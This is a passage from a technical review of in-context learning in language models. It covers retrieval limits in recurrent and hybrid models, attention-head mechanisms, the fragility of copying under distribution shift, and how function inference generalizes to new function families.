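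Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs, each with different random starting weights, at each of five Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, but at very different times even in models of the same size. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never did.

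Just before these models learned the task, they failed at it mainly because they didn't attend to the right tokens. The researchers patched the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the difference in performance, so the earlier model could already do much of the rest of the computation.

Because runs vary this much, a small gap in a single run is weak evidence of a fixed order. OLMo-2-7B, for example, learned the second ending at about 338 billion tokens, and the shift in influence began somewhere between 336 and 630 billion, so another run could plausibly reverse the two. The gap between copying a new word at 11 billion tokens and writing a missing combination at 3.6 trillion is much less likely to be due to chance.

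## Retrieval and function inference in models with a fixed-size memory

Nearly all the models discussed so far are transformers, which store the keys and values of every token they have read. Any earlier token stays available, but the memory grows with the text, so long texts become expensive to process. *Recurrent* models avoid this by keeping a *state*, a fixed set of numbers that they update after each token:

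$$s_t = u(s_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad \text{prediction}_t = r(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after token $x_t$, and the model learns the functions $u$ and $r$ in training. Once the model has moved past a token, it can use only the information about that token that remains in the state. Modern versions include *state-space models* such as Mamba and *linear attention* models such as Gated DeltaNet.

In the simplest form of linear attention, the state is a matrix. Each token adds the product of its value and its key, and a query reads from the sum:

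$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Without a softmax to concentrate the weight on one position, every value whose key overlaps with the query contributes to the output. At most $d$ keys of $d$ numbers each can all be at right angles to one another, so with more than $d$ different keys, some must interfere. Real models also make room for new entries by letting old ones fade until they are lost.

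### How much memory each ability needs

Suppose a model reads $n$ random tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ and then has to repeat them. There are $V^n$ possible strings, so telling them apart takes $n \log_2 V$ bits. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 15,600 bits.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this into a limit on accuracy. A state of $b$ bits can take $2^b$ different values, and everything the model writes after reading the string depends on that value. It can therefore reproduce at most $2^b$ of the $V^n$ strings:

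$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le 2^{\,b - n \log_2 V}.$$

A model whose state is ten bits too small to store a random string can copy it correctly at most about once in a thousand tries. Adding weights doesn't raise this limit, because the weights are the same for every string. By contrast, Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy random strings with a width that grows only logarithmically with their length, although it stores more keys and values as the text gets longer.

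Now take the regression task from earlier, in which a model has to infer 20 unknown weights from examples of $y = w \cdot x$. Least squares needs only two running sums:

$$A = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top, \qquad b = \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \hat w = A^{-1} b.$$

For the doubling examples 1→2, 2→4 and 3→6, the sums are 14 and 28, which gives a weight of 2. Another example would change the sums but wouldn't add a third number to remember. The standard way to do this one example at a time is *recursive least squares*, which keeps a matrix $P$ (in effect the inverse of $A$) and updates it along with the weights:

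$$P \leftarrow P - \frac{P x x^\top P}{1 + x^\top P x}, \qquad \hat w \leftarrow \hat w + P x\,(y - \hat w \cdot x).$$

With 20 variables, $P$ has 400 entries and $\hat w$ has 20, so the method stores 420 numbers regardless of the number of examples. At 32 bits each, that is about 13,400 bits, slightly less than the 1,000 random tokens need. Doubling the prompt length doubles the memory needed for copying but leaves the memory needed for regression unchanged.

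The counting argument therefore predicts that, as the context grows, a model with a fixed-size state will lose the ability to retrieve arbitrary items but keep the ability to infer a linear function. This prediction depends on whether the context has a short summary, and some functions don't allow one. If a function gives every input a random output, learning it takes as much memory as storing the list of pairs.

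Retrieval can also require little memory if the model knows in advance what to look for. Jelassi and colleagues tested this by training models to find a short sequence in a string of up to 30 tokens and output what followed it. On longer strings, the recurrent models did poorly when the sequence to find came after the string, but were perfect when it came first, because they could ignore everything that didn't match.

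Some states even have an update that resembles regression. In the notation of Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, the update in Gated DeltaNet, leaving out the fading, is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^\top.$$

This update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error of predicting the value from the key, with $\beta_t$ as the learning rate. But trained models may not use it that way. Allen-Zhu found that plain linear attention with fading did almost as well as a model with this update on standard benchmarks, once both had extra connections between neighbouring tokens. Much of the update's benefit may therefore come from mixing nearby tokens.

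### Early tests of recall

*Associative recall* means returning the value that was paired with a given key. In the multi-query version, several questions follow one list:

> fox 3, lamp 8, river 5, coin 1; river → ?, fox → ?, coin → ?

The answers are 5, 3 and 1. The model has to store every pair because the list doesn't indicate which ones it will need later. It has to retain information in a similar way to predict a name or an unusual phrase that recurs in ordinary text.

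*Zoology* (2023) connected this ability to language modelling. According to the summary in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025), associative recall accounted for most of the performance gap between attention models and those using gated convolutions, which combine tokens with fixed filters. Models that could adjust their updates to the input did better at recall than those that couldn't, which is one reason Mamba looked promising at the time.

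Jelassi and colleagues then compared Mamba with Pythia transformers trained on the same text. The Mamba models generally predicted that text slightly better but were much worse at retrieving information from their context. Given a list of at least 70 names and phone numbers, even a 410-million-parameter Pythia model found the requested number more often than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. Shuffling the words of a passage made copying harder for both kinds of model, but especially for Mamba, and the largest Mamba model scored zero on shuffled passages of 300 tokens. This is expected if Mamba is limited by its memory, because shuffled text is harder to compress.

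Models with a fixed-size memory did better on function inference than on retrieval. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024), Park and colleagues trained Mamba and transformers from scratch on in-context learning tasks. Mamba did about as well as the transformers on standard regression but worse on tasks that required less common kinds of retrieval, and adding attention layers helped on those tasks. These results match the split the counting argument predicts, but they cover only small models trained directly on the tasks.

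Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, proved that a recurrent model can't make up for its small memory by writing out intermediate steps before answering. Their argument is like the one that limits one-layer transformers. Someone could save the model's state after it had read a list of pairs, then restart from that state with a question about each key in turn. The model could write intermediate steps each time, and its answers would together give the whole list, so the saved state must have contained the list. The longest list such a model can reliably search therefore grows only in proportion to the size of its state.

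Some problems that don't look like retrieval still require it. For example, deciding whether a network of points is a tree, with exactly one path between any two points, also needs memory that grows with the network. Wen and colleagues proved that adding a single transformer layer, or letting the model search its own context, removes this limit. With enough intermediate steps, the extended model can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training would find them.

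### Failures on short texts

Recurrent models show the same gap between what a model could do and what it learns, even on prompts short enough to fit in their memory. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Yet when they trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed roughly a hundred times as many examples as the transformers.

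Allen-Zhu found a similar problem in much larger models. The study trained transformers and three kinds of linear model from scratch, at up to 8 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of text. Each test prompt gave the birth years of five people and asked for one of them, with unrelated text mixed in between. Guessing among the five years would be right 20 percent of the time. These are the accuracies at 8 billion parameters, in percent:

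| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1 | at least 99.1 |
| 500 | at least 99.5 | 94.9–98.2 |
| 2,000 | above 97 | at most 68.2 |

The worst linear model with 1.3 billion parameters got only 72.5 percent right when given 500 unrelated tokens. The linear models nevertheless matched or beat the transformers on standard tests of knowledge and common sense. They also had some training advantages, including longer contexts at the two smaller sizes.

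Each layer of the 8-billion-parameter linear models has a state of about a million numbers, far more than needed to store five names and years. So the difficulty must be in deciding what to keep, protecting it from later text, or reading it out. Allen-Zhu suggests that linear models learn these skills slowly and might acquire them with much more training or better data.

Even with every token available, most transformers also did little better than chance on questions that required two steps, such as finding whose birth year a person shared and then finding that year. The largest transformers reached about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing, but lost most of that advantage when the context included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

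### Two kinds of head that work together

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 5 percent of a transformer's attention heads were critical for retrieval. They called these *retrieval heads*. Bick and colleagues later found that retrieval depends on two kinds of head, which are in different layers and have different functions.

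Their main example was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which the model has to answer with a letter, so it must identify the right answer and also find the letter that goes with it. If option B is "Access Point", a *Gather head* first collects the letter and the words of that option into the vector at the end of its line. At the end of the prompt, an *Aggregate head* compares the vectors for all the options, attends mostly to the right one and passes on its content, including the letter.

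To test this, Bick and colleagues removed the last layers of Llama-3.1-8B and all but one head in each of the last two remaining layers. This pruned model still scored 66 percent on MMLU. Disabling its Gather head lowered the score to 24 percent, and disabling its Aggregate head lowered it to 26 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. The model's average on tests that don't require choosing a letter stayed at 39 percent in both cases.

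This is strong evidence that the two heads work together, but pruning also removed any other heads that could have replaced them. The effect was smaller in the full model, where accuracy at looking up a word in a list of 20 pairs fell from 86 to 76 percent without the Gather head and to 62 percent without the Aggregate head.

Recurrent models develop components with the same two roles, but the components are less precise. An Aggregate head in Mamba attends to the right summary and also to its neighbours, and several weaker heads share the role. To see how much this matters, Bick and colleagues trained each layer of a recurrent model separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. The copy scored 64 percent on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 percent on MMLU, where Llama scored 67. Replacing one recurrent head with the original attention head raised the MMLU score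 to 44 percent, and replacing a second raised it to 50, closing half the gap with Llama.

### Hybrid models

Many recent models are *hybrids*, which combine a few softmax (ordinary) attention layers with many linear ones. Qwen3.5, for example, has one softmax layer for every three linear layers. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) converted two transformers of about 3 billion parameters into hybrids and varied the number of softmax layers kept. Scores on RULER, a set of tests that require finding information in long texts, rose steadily with the number of softmax layers. Scores on common-sense questions were close to the original model's even with one softmax layer.

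This is good evidence that retrieval depends on something that most other tasks don't. But common-sense questions and the knowledge tests that Bick and colleagues used mainly test what a model has stored in its weights, so neither study shows whether function inference survives when retrieval declines. The best evidence that it does, in models trained on text, is still indirect, such as the finding that some models without attention can follow flipped labels.

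Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that softmax and linear layers divide the work of retrieval in hybrid models. They gave the models eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, retrieval first appeared at a particular softmax layer, but the linear layers just before it determined what that layer looked for.

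They showed this by patching the output of those linear layers, at the last position, from one prompt into another with the same list but a different question. The model then answered the first prompt's question 97 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the format of the list. Patching any other group of linear layers had no effect. Further tests showed that the layers that did have an effect mainly change the softmax layer's query and hardly change its keys. The state of these linear layers just before the last token already identifies the requested item, which is little enough information for a fixed-size state to hold.

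Removing the same linear layers reduced the softmax layer's attention to the right pair from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers compensated. In the smaller Qwen3.5 model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, removing the corresponding layers lowered accuracy to 13 percent.

The computation also works across models with different kinds of linear layer. Zeng and colleagues replaced the Mamba-2 layers in two Granite models with the corresponding Gated DeltaNet layers from Qwen3.5. They fitted linear maps to translate between the models' vectors but left the models' weights unchanged. Accuracy was 92 percent in the smaller Granite model and 94 percent in the larger one, compared with 1 percent or less when they removed the layers. Transfer from the larger Granite model to Qwen3.5 worked much less well. All of these prompts had short lists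 of single-token words, so the same division of labour may not hold for long documents.

### Losing recall during fine-tuning

Since hybrids have few softmax layers, small changes to those layers can severely damage retrieval. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, fine-tuned hybrids on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The 9-billion-parameter HypeNet model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 17.6 to 39.8 percent, but its accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a text of 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2 to 9.4 percent.

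The effect varied by test and model size. On a harder version of the test with 32,000 tokens, the same model improved from 53.0 to 98.2 percent, and a 5-billion-parameter model lost much less overall. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers didn't cause the losses, and it raised the larger model's score on the 256,000-token test to 78.4 percent.

Zhou and colleagues propose that worked solutions mostly train attention between nearby tokens, because each step depends on the one before it. In their analysis, the training signal for an attention score shrinks exponentially with distance, which would gradually change the queries and keys used to find distant text. But they observed a similar decay in ordinary training, where the models had learned long-range retrieval, so the decay alone can't explain the loss of retrieval.

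A more direct test was to return the query and key matrices in the softmax layers to their state before fine-tuning and leave all other weights as fine-tuned. In the HypeNet model with 9 billion parameters, this raised accuracy from 17.4 to 44.0 percent at 128,000 tokens, but only from 9.4 to 19.6 percent at 256,000. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by about 2 points. In a smaller model of the same family, restoring the value matrices instead didn't bring back recall. Changes to the query and key matrices therefore account for part of the lost recall, and a model can keep most of its gains in reasoning when these matrices are restored.

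### Finding an item by position or by content

Retrieval can also change when every token remains available. Most transformers use *rotary position encoding* (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so their match score reflects the distance between them. Some newer models use RoPE only in layers that attend to a short window of recent tokens, and use no position encoding in layers that attend to the whole text. The window layers also have a bounded memory, since they drop everything beyond a fixed distance.

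Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, studied how this affects retrieval. Suppose a prompt lists 20 objects and the box each one is in, followed by a question about where the hat is. The model could use the hat's position in the list, say third, and return the third box. Enouen and Galhotra call this method *positional*. The model could also look up the box associated with "hat" or follow a stored pointer to the answer itself, and they call both of these methods *semantic*. They patched activations between pairs of prompts in which each method led to a different box.

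In 13 models that used RoPE in every layer, the ratio of positional to semantic answers was at least 0.59. In nine models that varied the encoding between layers, it was at most 0.53. That gap is narrow, and the models also differed in size and training data. A comparison of three models with 665 million parameters and the same training settings is more convincing. The retrieval columns give accuracy in percent:

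| Model | Positional-to-semantic ratio | Return all values for a key | Pick one of four keys, no shared words | Pick one of four keys, two shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, full attention | 0.30 | 35.0 | 97.0 | 84.6 |
| RoPE, some window layers | 0.40 | 44.0 | 92.6 | 75.4 |
| RoPE in window layers only | 0.14 | 80.8 | 88.2 | 57.4 |

Adding windows made retrieval more semantic only when the full-attention layers also lost their position encoding. A simple classifier could then identify an item's place in the list from the model's activations 82.7 percent of the time, down from 94.8, but it could still identify the associated object more than 99 percent of the time. The model may have relied more on content because it had weaker information about order.

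The change made the model much better at collecting several values but worse at choosing between similar keys. A possible explanation is that keys that share words are harder to tell apart by content, while their positions differ as much as before. This fits the growing gap between the models in the last two columns, although Enouen and Galhotra didn't test it by changing the retrieval method within a single model. Across all 13 RULER tasks, the model with RoPE only in its window layers averaged 58.3, compared with 47.1 for the one with RoPE and full attention throughout, so the average doesn't show its lower accuracy on similar keys.

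## When copying survives a change of distribution

Language models often process text that differs from their training data. Researchers call this difference a *distribution shift*. In principle, copying should still work on such text, because the match score in an induction circuit depends only on whether two tokens are the same. A model that has learned to find a match and output the token that followed it should therefore be able to copy tokens that rarely repeated in its training data. The distance between the two occurrences, the length of the text and its familiarity shouldn't matter either.

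This argument assumes that the model learned that rule. Other methods may predict the training data just as well, and the difference shows only when the data change.

### New token frequencies

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens. They drew the tokens from 64 symbols with power-law frequencies, so a few symbols were common and most were rare. In each sequence, a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice among other random tokens. In the test, all symbols were equally common and the repeated segment had 25 tokens.

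A two-layer model with one attention head per layer first learned only which symbols were common. This reduced its errors on the training distribution but not on the test distribution. After about 2,000 training steps, its errors fell abruptly on both. A one-layer model never got past the first stage.

The two-layer model ended up making fewer errors on the test distribution than on the training distribution. Song and colleagues attribute this to the longer segment, which gave the model more to match. The experiment is therefore good evidence that copying survives new token frequencies, but it hardly tests greater length. It also doesn't test entirely new tokens, because every symbol appeared in training.

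The abrupt improvement came when the two layers began to use the same part of the residual stream. Song and colleagues explain it as follows:

1. The value and output matrices of the first-layer (previous-token) head determine which directions of the residual stream it writes to.
2. The query and key matrices of the second-layer (induction) head determine which directions it reads from.
3. Early in training, the two sets of directions are unrelated, so the second head can't use what the first one wrote.
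4. Later, the directions line up, and the match score becomes highest when the current token is the same as the one stored by the first head.

Let $W_{OV}$ combine the first head's value and output matrices, and let $W_{QK}$ combine the second head's query and key matrices. In the notation used earlier for the induction circuit, the match score is

$$s_{ij} = e(t_i)^\top\, W_{QK} W_{OV}\; e(t_{j-1}) \;\approx\; \lambda\; e(t_i)\cdot e(t_{j-1}).$$

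The approximation holds when the product of the two matrices is close to $\lambda$ times the identity matrix, which leaves every vector's direction unchanged. The same rule then works for every symbol, so rare symbols match as well as common ones.

Pretrained models also have such a shared subspace. Song and colleagues estimated it from the strongest induction heads, using 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of all dimensions in other models. When they removed it from the attention calculation in a quarter of the heads, copying became much less accurate. Keeping only this subspace in those heads did little harm.

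They also gave pretrained models examples of objects and their categories, with arbitrary symbols in place of "sport", "plant" and "animal". The models still did reasonably well, but disabling 50 induction heads lowered their accuracy much more than disabling 50 random heads. With the ordinary category names, disabling induction heads had little effect. This is probably because models can produce familiar labels from memory but have to copy unfamiliar ones from the prompt.

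Copying transferred only if the training data were varied enough. In another experiment, Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool. The model learned to copy with a pool of 1,000 segments and learned more slowly with 750. With fewer than about 740, it failed to learn the copying rule within 20,000 steps. When the pool was small, the model memorized the segments instead.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, had already seen a similar effect in language models. They drew 3 percent of the training tokens from a small set of text repeated many times. At the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied a paragraph of Harry Potter only as well as normally trained models a third of their size. Their loss on ordinary text worsened much less, to that of models at most 1.15 times smaller. Prefix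 matching by induction heads also worsened more than the overall loss. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, possibly because the models could memorize the repeated text but needed much of their capacity to do so.

### New positions

A model can also learn where the answer usually is. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied sequences in which a trigger token appears twice, and the model has to repeat the token that followed it the first time. In training, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equalled the number between the first answer and the second trigger. If this number is $\ell$, the second trigger is at position $T = 2\ell + 3$ and the answer is at position

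$$\ell + 2 = \frac{T+1}{2}.$$

A model can get every training example right by attending to this position, whatever tokens the sequence contains. In the example below, "fox" is the trigger and the correct answer is "green":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | lamp | coin | river | fox | **green** | tax | bolt | cup | fox |
| Test | lamp | fox | **green** | coin | river | tax | bolt | cup | fox |

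Both sequences end at position 9, so the shortcut outputs the token at position 5, which is "green" in the training sequence but "river" in the test sequence. An induction head would copy the token after the earlier "fox", which is "green" in both.

Kawata and colleagues analysed a one-layer model that receives each token together with the one before it, so it doesn't need a previous-token head. After one large update to each of its weight matrices, the model learns a mixture of the positional shortcut and matching. Each value of $\ell$ creates its own positional link, such as from position 9 to 5 or from 11 to 6, but all values strengthen the same link between the trigger and the token that follows it. Varying the distance therefore weakens the shortcut relative to matching.

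If $q_\ell$ is the probability of $\ell$ in training, the balance depends on what they call the *max-sum ratio*:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

The numerator reflects the strongest positional link, and the denominator reflects the link for matching. Longer sequences contribute less because the model initially spreads its attention evenly, so each position in a longer sequence receives a smaller share. If $\ell$ is always 3, $R = 1$. If $\ell$ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, $R$ is about 0.27. For the equally wide range 13 to 18, $R$ is about 0.20.

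Kawata and colleagues proved that the model copies correctly wherever the triggers appear if $R$ is low enough, and fails on some sequences if $R$ is too high. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of different triggers, since each sequence strengthens matching only for its own trigger. This model is less general than the one in Song and colleagues' account because it learns a separate link for each trigger. The tests only moved familiar triggers to new positions.

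The theory also relies on a very simplified form of training. When the researchers trained a three-layer transformer in the standard way, more varied distances again led to better copying and fewer positional errors, but the change was more gradual. More varied distances probably help language models copy too, though the exact threshold may not apply to them.

### Longer and more repetitive strings

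Exact copying gets harder with length even if a model uses the right method throughout, because each extra token is another chance to make an error. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this effect to help explain why models rarely reproduce data exactly in generated code once the data exceed a certain length.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters on copying random tokens at a length of 2,048, which was within its training context. The model's loss was 13.8 nats, too high to come from occasional slips, since a uniform guess would give 10.8. On a geometric average, the model gave the correct token about a twentieth of the probability that guessing would have.

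Larger models do much better on random text. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on strings with long runs of one letter. When the string was a single letter repeated 300 times, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many letters, too few or none at all. Errors that accumulate with length can't explain these failures, because the models had little trouble with random strings of the same length.

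The likely cause is that the match is no longer unique. In a long run of "b", almost every "b" follows another "b", so a match doesn't show how far the copy has got or when to stop. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of this in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, using strings made from two symbols. They repeated a short block until the string had 1,000 tokens, then flipped some tokens at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all copied less accurately when more of the blocks remained identical. On other strings with many repeated parts, accuracy also fell with length, often to well below 50 percent.

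A model could avoid the ambiguity by tracking its position in the string. But the distance between a token and its copy depends on the length of the string, so no fixed distance works for every prompt. Wen, Zhang and colleagues made the positional method easier by numbering tokens by line and column instead of in a single sequence. If the copy starts on a new line, each copied token is a fixed number of columns from its original. A one-layer model with this numbering, trained on strings of up to 100 tokens, perfectly copied strings more than 1,000 times as long. Most of this advantage disappeared when another symbol replaced the line break.

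Guo and colleagues gave a two-layer model a different way to track position. Four heads record each token's distance from a marker at the start of the string or its copy, but only as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. They trained the model on strings of up to 2,000 letters, including many with long runs. At lengths from 2,008 to 5,000, its average accuracy was at least 98 percent on random strings and on both kinds of repetitive string tested. At 5,008, its accuracy on random strings was 0.35 percent.

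The model fails suddenly because the four remainders repeat every $5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 = 5{,}005$ positions, which makes position 3 indistinguishable from position 5,008. Using position was a misleading shortcut in Kawata and colleagues' task, but here it is the more reliable method as long as each position has a unique code.

### Altered quotations

Copying can also fail because the model has memorized a different continuation. Suppose a model is asked to repeat "All the world's a pigeon" and has written "All the world's a". An induction head would promote "pigeon", while the memorized line from Shakespeare would promote "stage". If copying adds 5 to the logit of "pigeon" and memorization adds 7 to that of "stage", then "stage" becomes about seven times as probable as "pigeon", other things being equal. The model will probably write "stage" even though the induction head found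 the right word.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reported this kind of failure in the results of a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, models had to repeat sentences exactly, including famous quotations with one word changed and sentences with spelling mistakes. Small models usually repeated the altered word, while larger ones more often restored the usual one. In another task, models had to produce a familiar phrase with an unusual ending, and larger models again tended to do worse.

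Newer models can partly overcome this by reasoning before they answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran both tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three got better at repeating altered sentences as they reasoned longer. On the unusual endings, o3 and o4-mini also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

Models that read text from images still make similar corrections. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested two 4-billion-parameter models on documents containing scrambled or misspelled words. Telling the models to leave mistakes alone reduced the additional errors by roughly 30 to 50 percent but made them slightly less accurate on unaltered text. Some of these errors may come from misreading the image, so this is weaker evidence about copying than a test on text would be.

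More recent and much broader tests use facts instead of quotations. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models statements that contradicted what they had learned in training. Models tended to favour the memorized answer more when they were larger or when the question was about more frequently mentioned people and places. But rewording the question alone could shift the probability of the memorized answer by up to 95 percentage points. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) likewise found that models followed the context less often when a fact was better known. One Llama model followed the context 85 percent of the time for the least certain facts and 54 percent of the time for the most certain.

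Repeating the text in the prompt may shift the balance back towards copying. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) used classifiers to measure signs of memorization and repetition in a model's activations. When exact copies of a memorized passage preceded it, the signs of repetition grew stronger and those of memorization grew weaker. Copying and recall predict the same words in this case, so the experiment doesn't show how many copies a model would need to reproduce an altered quotation correctly.

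Copying therefore transfers to a new distribution when matching by content was easier to learn in training than memorizing the text or its layout. The match must also be unique, and memorized text must not override it. Ordinary text probably favours matching for names and short phrases, because they are too varied to memorize and recur at many different distances. It gives a model much less practice at counting 300 identical letters or repeating a misquotation of Shakespeare.

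## When function inference survives a change of distribution

Copying can work on new data because the match between two tokens doesn't depend on which tokens they are. Function inference has no equally general basis, so whether it works on new data depends on what has changed. Suppose a model trained on many prompts with linear rules, such as $y = 2x$ and $y = 0.5x$, and with inputs between −3 and 3. The test could then differ in three ways:

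- **New inputs:** the rule is still $y = 2x$, but the inputs are between 10 and 20.
- **A new function from a known family:** the rule is $y = 1.37x$, which never came up in training.
- **A new family of functions:** the rule is $y = x^2$.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) call a change in the inputs a *covariate shift* and a change in the function a *task-function shift*. Functions from a known family can also differ in how new they are. If all the slopes in training were between 0 and 3, a slope of 1.37 is within that range, but −2 is not. Much of the disagreement about whether models can learn new functions comes from researchers testing different shifts.

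New inputs can cause errors even when the function is familiar. The attention head that carries out one step of gradient descent on the doubling examples needs a learning rate of 3/14, which is exactly right for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. If the examples are 2→4, 4→8 and 6→12, the rule is still doubling, but the same head computes

$$\Delta w = \frac{3/14}{3}\,(2\cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 8 + 6 \cdot 12) = \frac{112}{14} = 8,$$

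and multiplies the query by 8. This fits an earlier theoretical result that Kwon and colleagues describe, in which a single layer of linear attention could handle new weights but not new inputs.

Results for full transformers are mixed. Garg and colleagues found that their models handled several changes to the inputs, while a 2023 study found that transformers failed on new inputs. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) suggest that the training inputs in the 2023 study weren't varied enough. In their own experiments, training on more varied inputs improved results on new ones, though the improvement was noisy.

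### Functions with a prior of zero

The Bayesian account of in-context learning predicts that some functions are impossible to learn from a prompt. Let $D$ be the examples and $p(f)$ the prior, which is the probability that the learner gives to function $f$ before seeing them. Then

$$p(f \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid f)\, p(f)}{\sum_g p(D \mid g)\, p(g)}.$$

If $p(f) = 0$, the right-hand side is zero however well $f$ fits the examples.

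Suppose a learner gives doubling and tripling equal probability, gives squaring none, and assumes that the outputs contain random errors with a variance of 1. The examples are 1→1, 2→4 and 3→9. Doubling misses them by 1, 0 and 3, and tripling by 2, 2 and 0, so the squared errors add up to 10 and 8. Tripling is therefore $e^{(10-8)/2} \approx 2.7$ times as likely as doubling. Adding 4→16 raises the totals to 74 and 24, and the ratio to $e^{25}$. The extra example has made the learner almost certain of the wrong rule, tripling, so it predicts 15 for the query 5 instead of 25.

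Wang and colleagues analysed this kind of selection for a model trained on a mixture of linear tasks. If $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ are the shares of two tasks in training, the ratio of their weights in the prediction becomes

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\; e^{\,\Psi_{\text{inputs}} + \Psi_{\text{function}}}.$$

The first term in the exponent is larger when the inputs in the prompt resemble the training inputs for task $\alpha$. Under some assumptions about the data, the second term gives more weight to the task whose function fits the examples better. Neither term can give weight to a task whose share in training was zero.

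However, a transformer can follow this formula with a prior broader than the exact set of functions it trained on. Garg and colleagues' model behaved as if its prior covered linear functions in general, not just those in its training data. The experiments below test how far beyond the training functions the prior can extend.

### Tests on new families of functions

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained small transformers on mixtures of function families. A model trained on both linear functions and sine waves could identify the family from the examples and predict well for either. When the function was a weighted sum of the two, its predictions were reasonable if one part dominated and erratic if both contributed substantially.

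Wang and colleagues studied how a model handles a family of functions it wasn't trained on. They trained three GPT-2 models from scratch, each on a different family of functions with 20 inputs: linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks. The quadratic functions squared each input and then took a weighted sum. They tested each model on all three families. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit a function from the model's training family, such as a linear function, to the examples in the prompt.

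With enough examples, each transformer's error approached that of the fitted model. The transformer trained on linear functions therefore did about as well on quadratic data as a linear fit, which is very badly. Take the examples −2→4, −1→1, 1→1 and 2→4, which all follow the rule $y = x^2$. The best slope for a line through zero is

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{-8 - 1 + 1 + 8}{10} = 0,$$

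so the fit predicts 0 for every query. The inputs in the experiment were also symmetric around zero, so the best linear prediction of these quadratic functions was always zero.

Another result makes it less likely that the similar errors are a coincidence. On unfamiliar functions, the transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions had a sharp peak in error when the prompt contained exactly 20 examples. A linear fit has the same peak. With 20 unknown weights and 20 examples, it can match every example exactly even if the data aren't linear, but this often requires extreme weights that give poor predictions for new inputs. The quadratic model shows the peak too because the functions it was trained on are linear in the squared inputs.

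Training on more functions from the same family didn't help. Wang and colleagues increased the number of linear functions in training to a million, and the model still failed on quadratic functions and neural networks. Training on all three families gave the model more kinds of function to select from. It did about as well on cubic functions, square roots and two other new families as the best single-family model, which was always the one trained on neural networks.

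### New labels for familiar functions

Models that learn to label film reviews "foo" and "bar" seem to contradict these results, since the labels are arbitrary. Wang and colleagues built a numerical version of this task. They computed a linear function of each input, rounded the result to get a class, and gave each class an arbitrary label that changed from prompt to prompt. The prompts were long enough that the right label had nearly always appeared earlier in the prompt.

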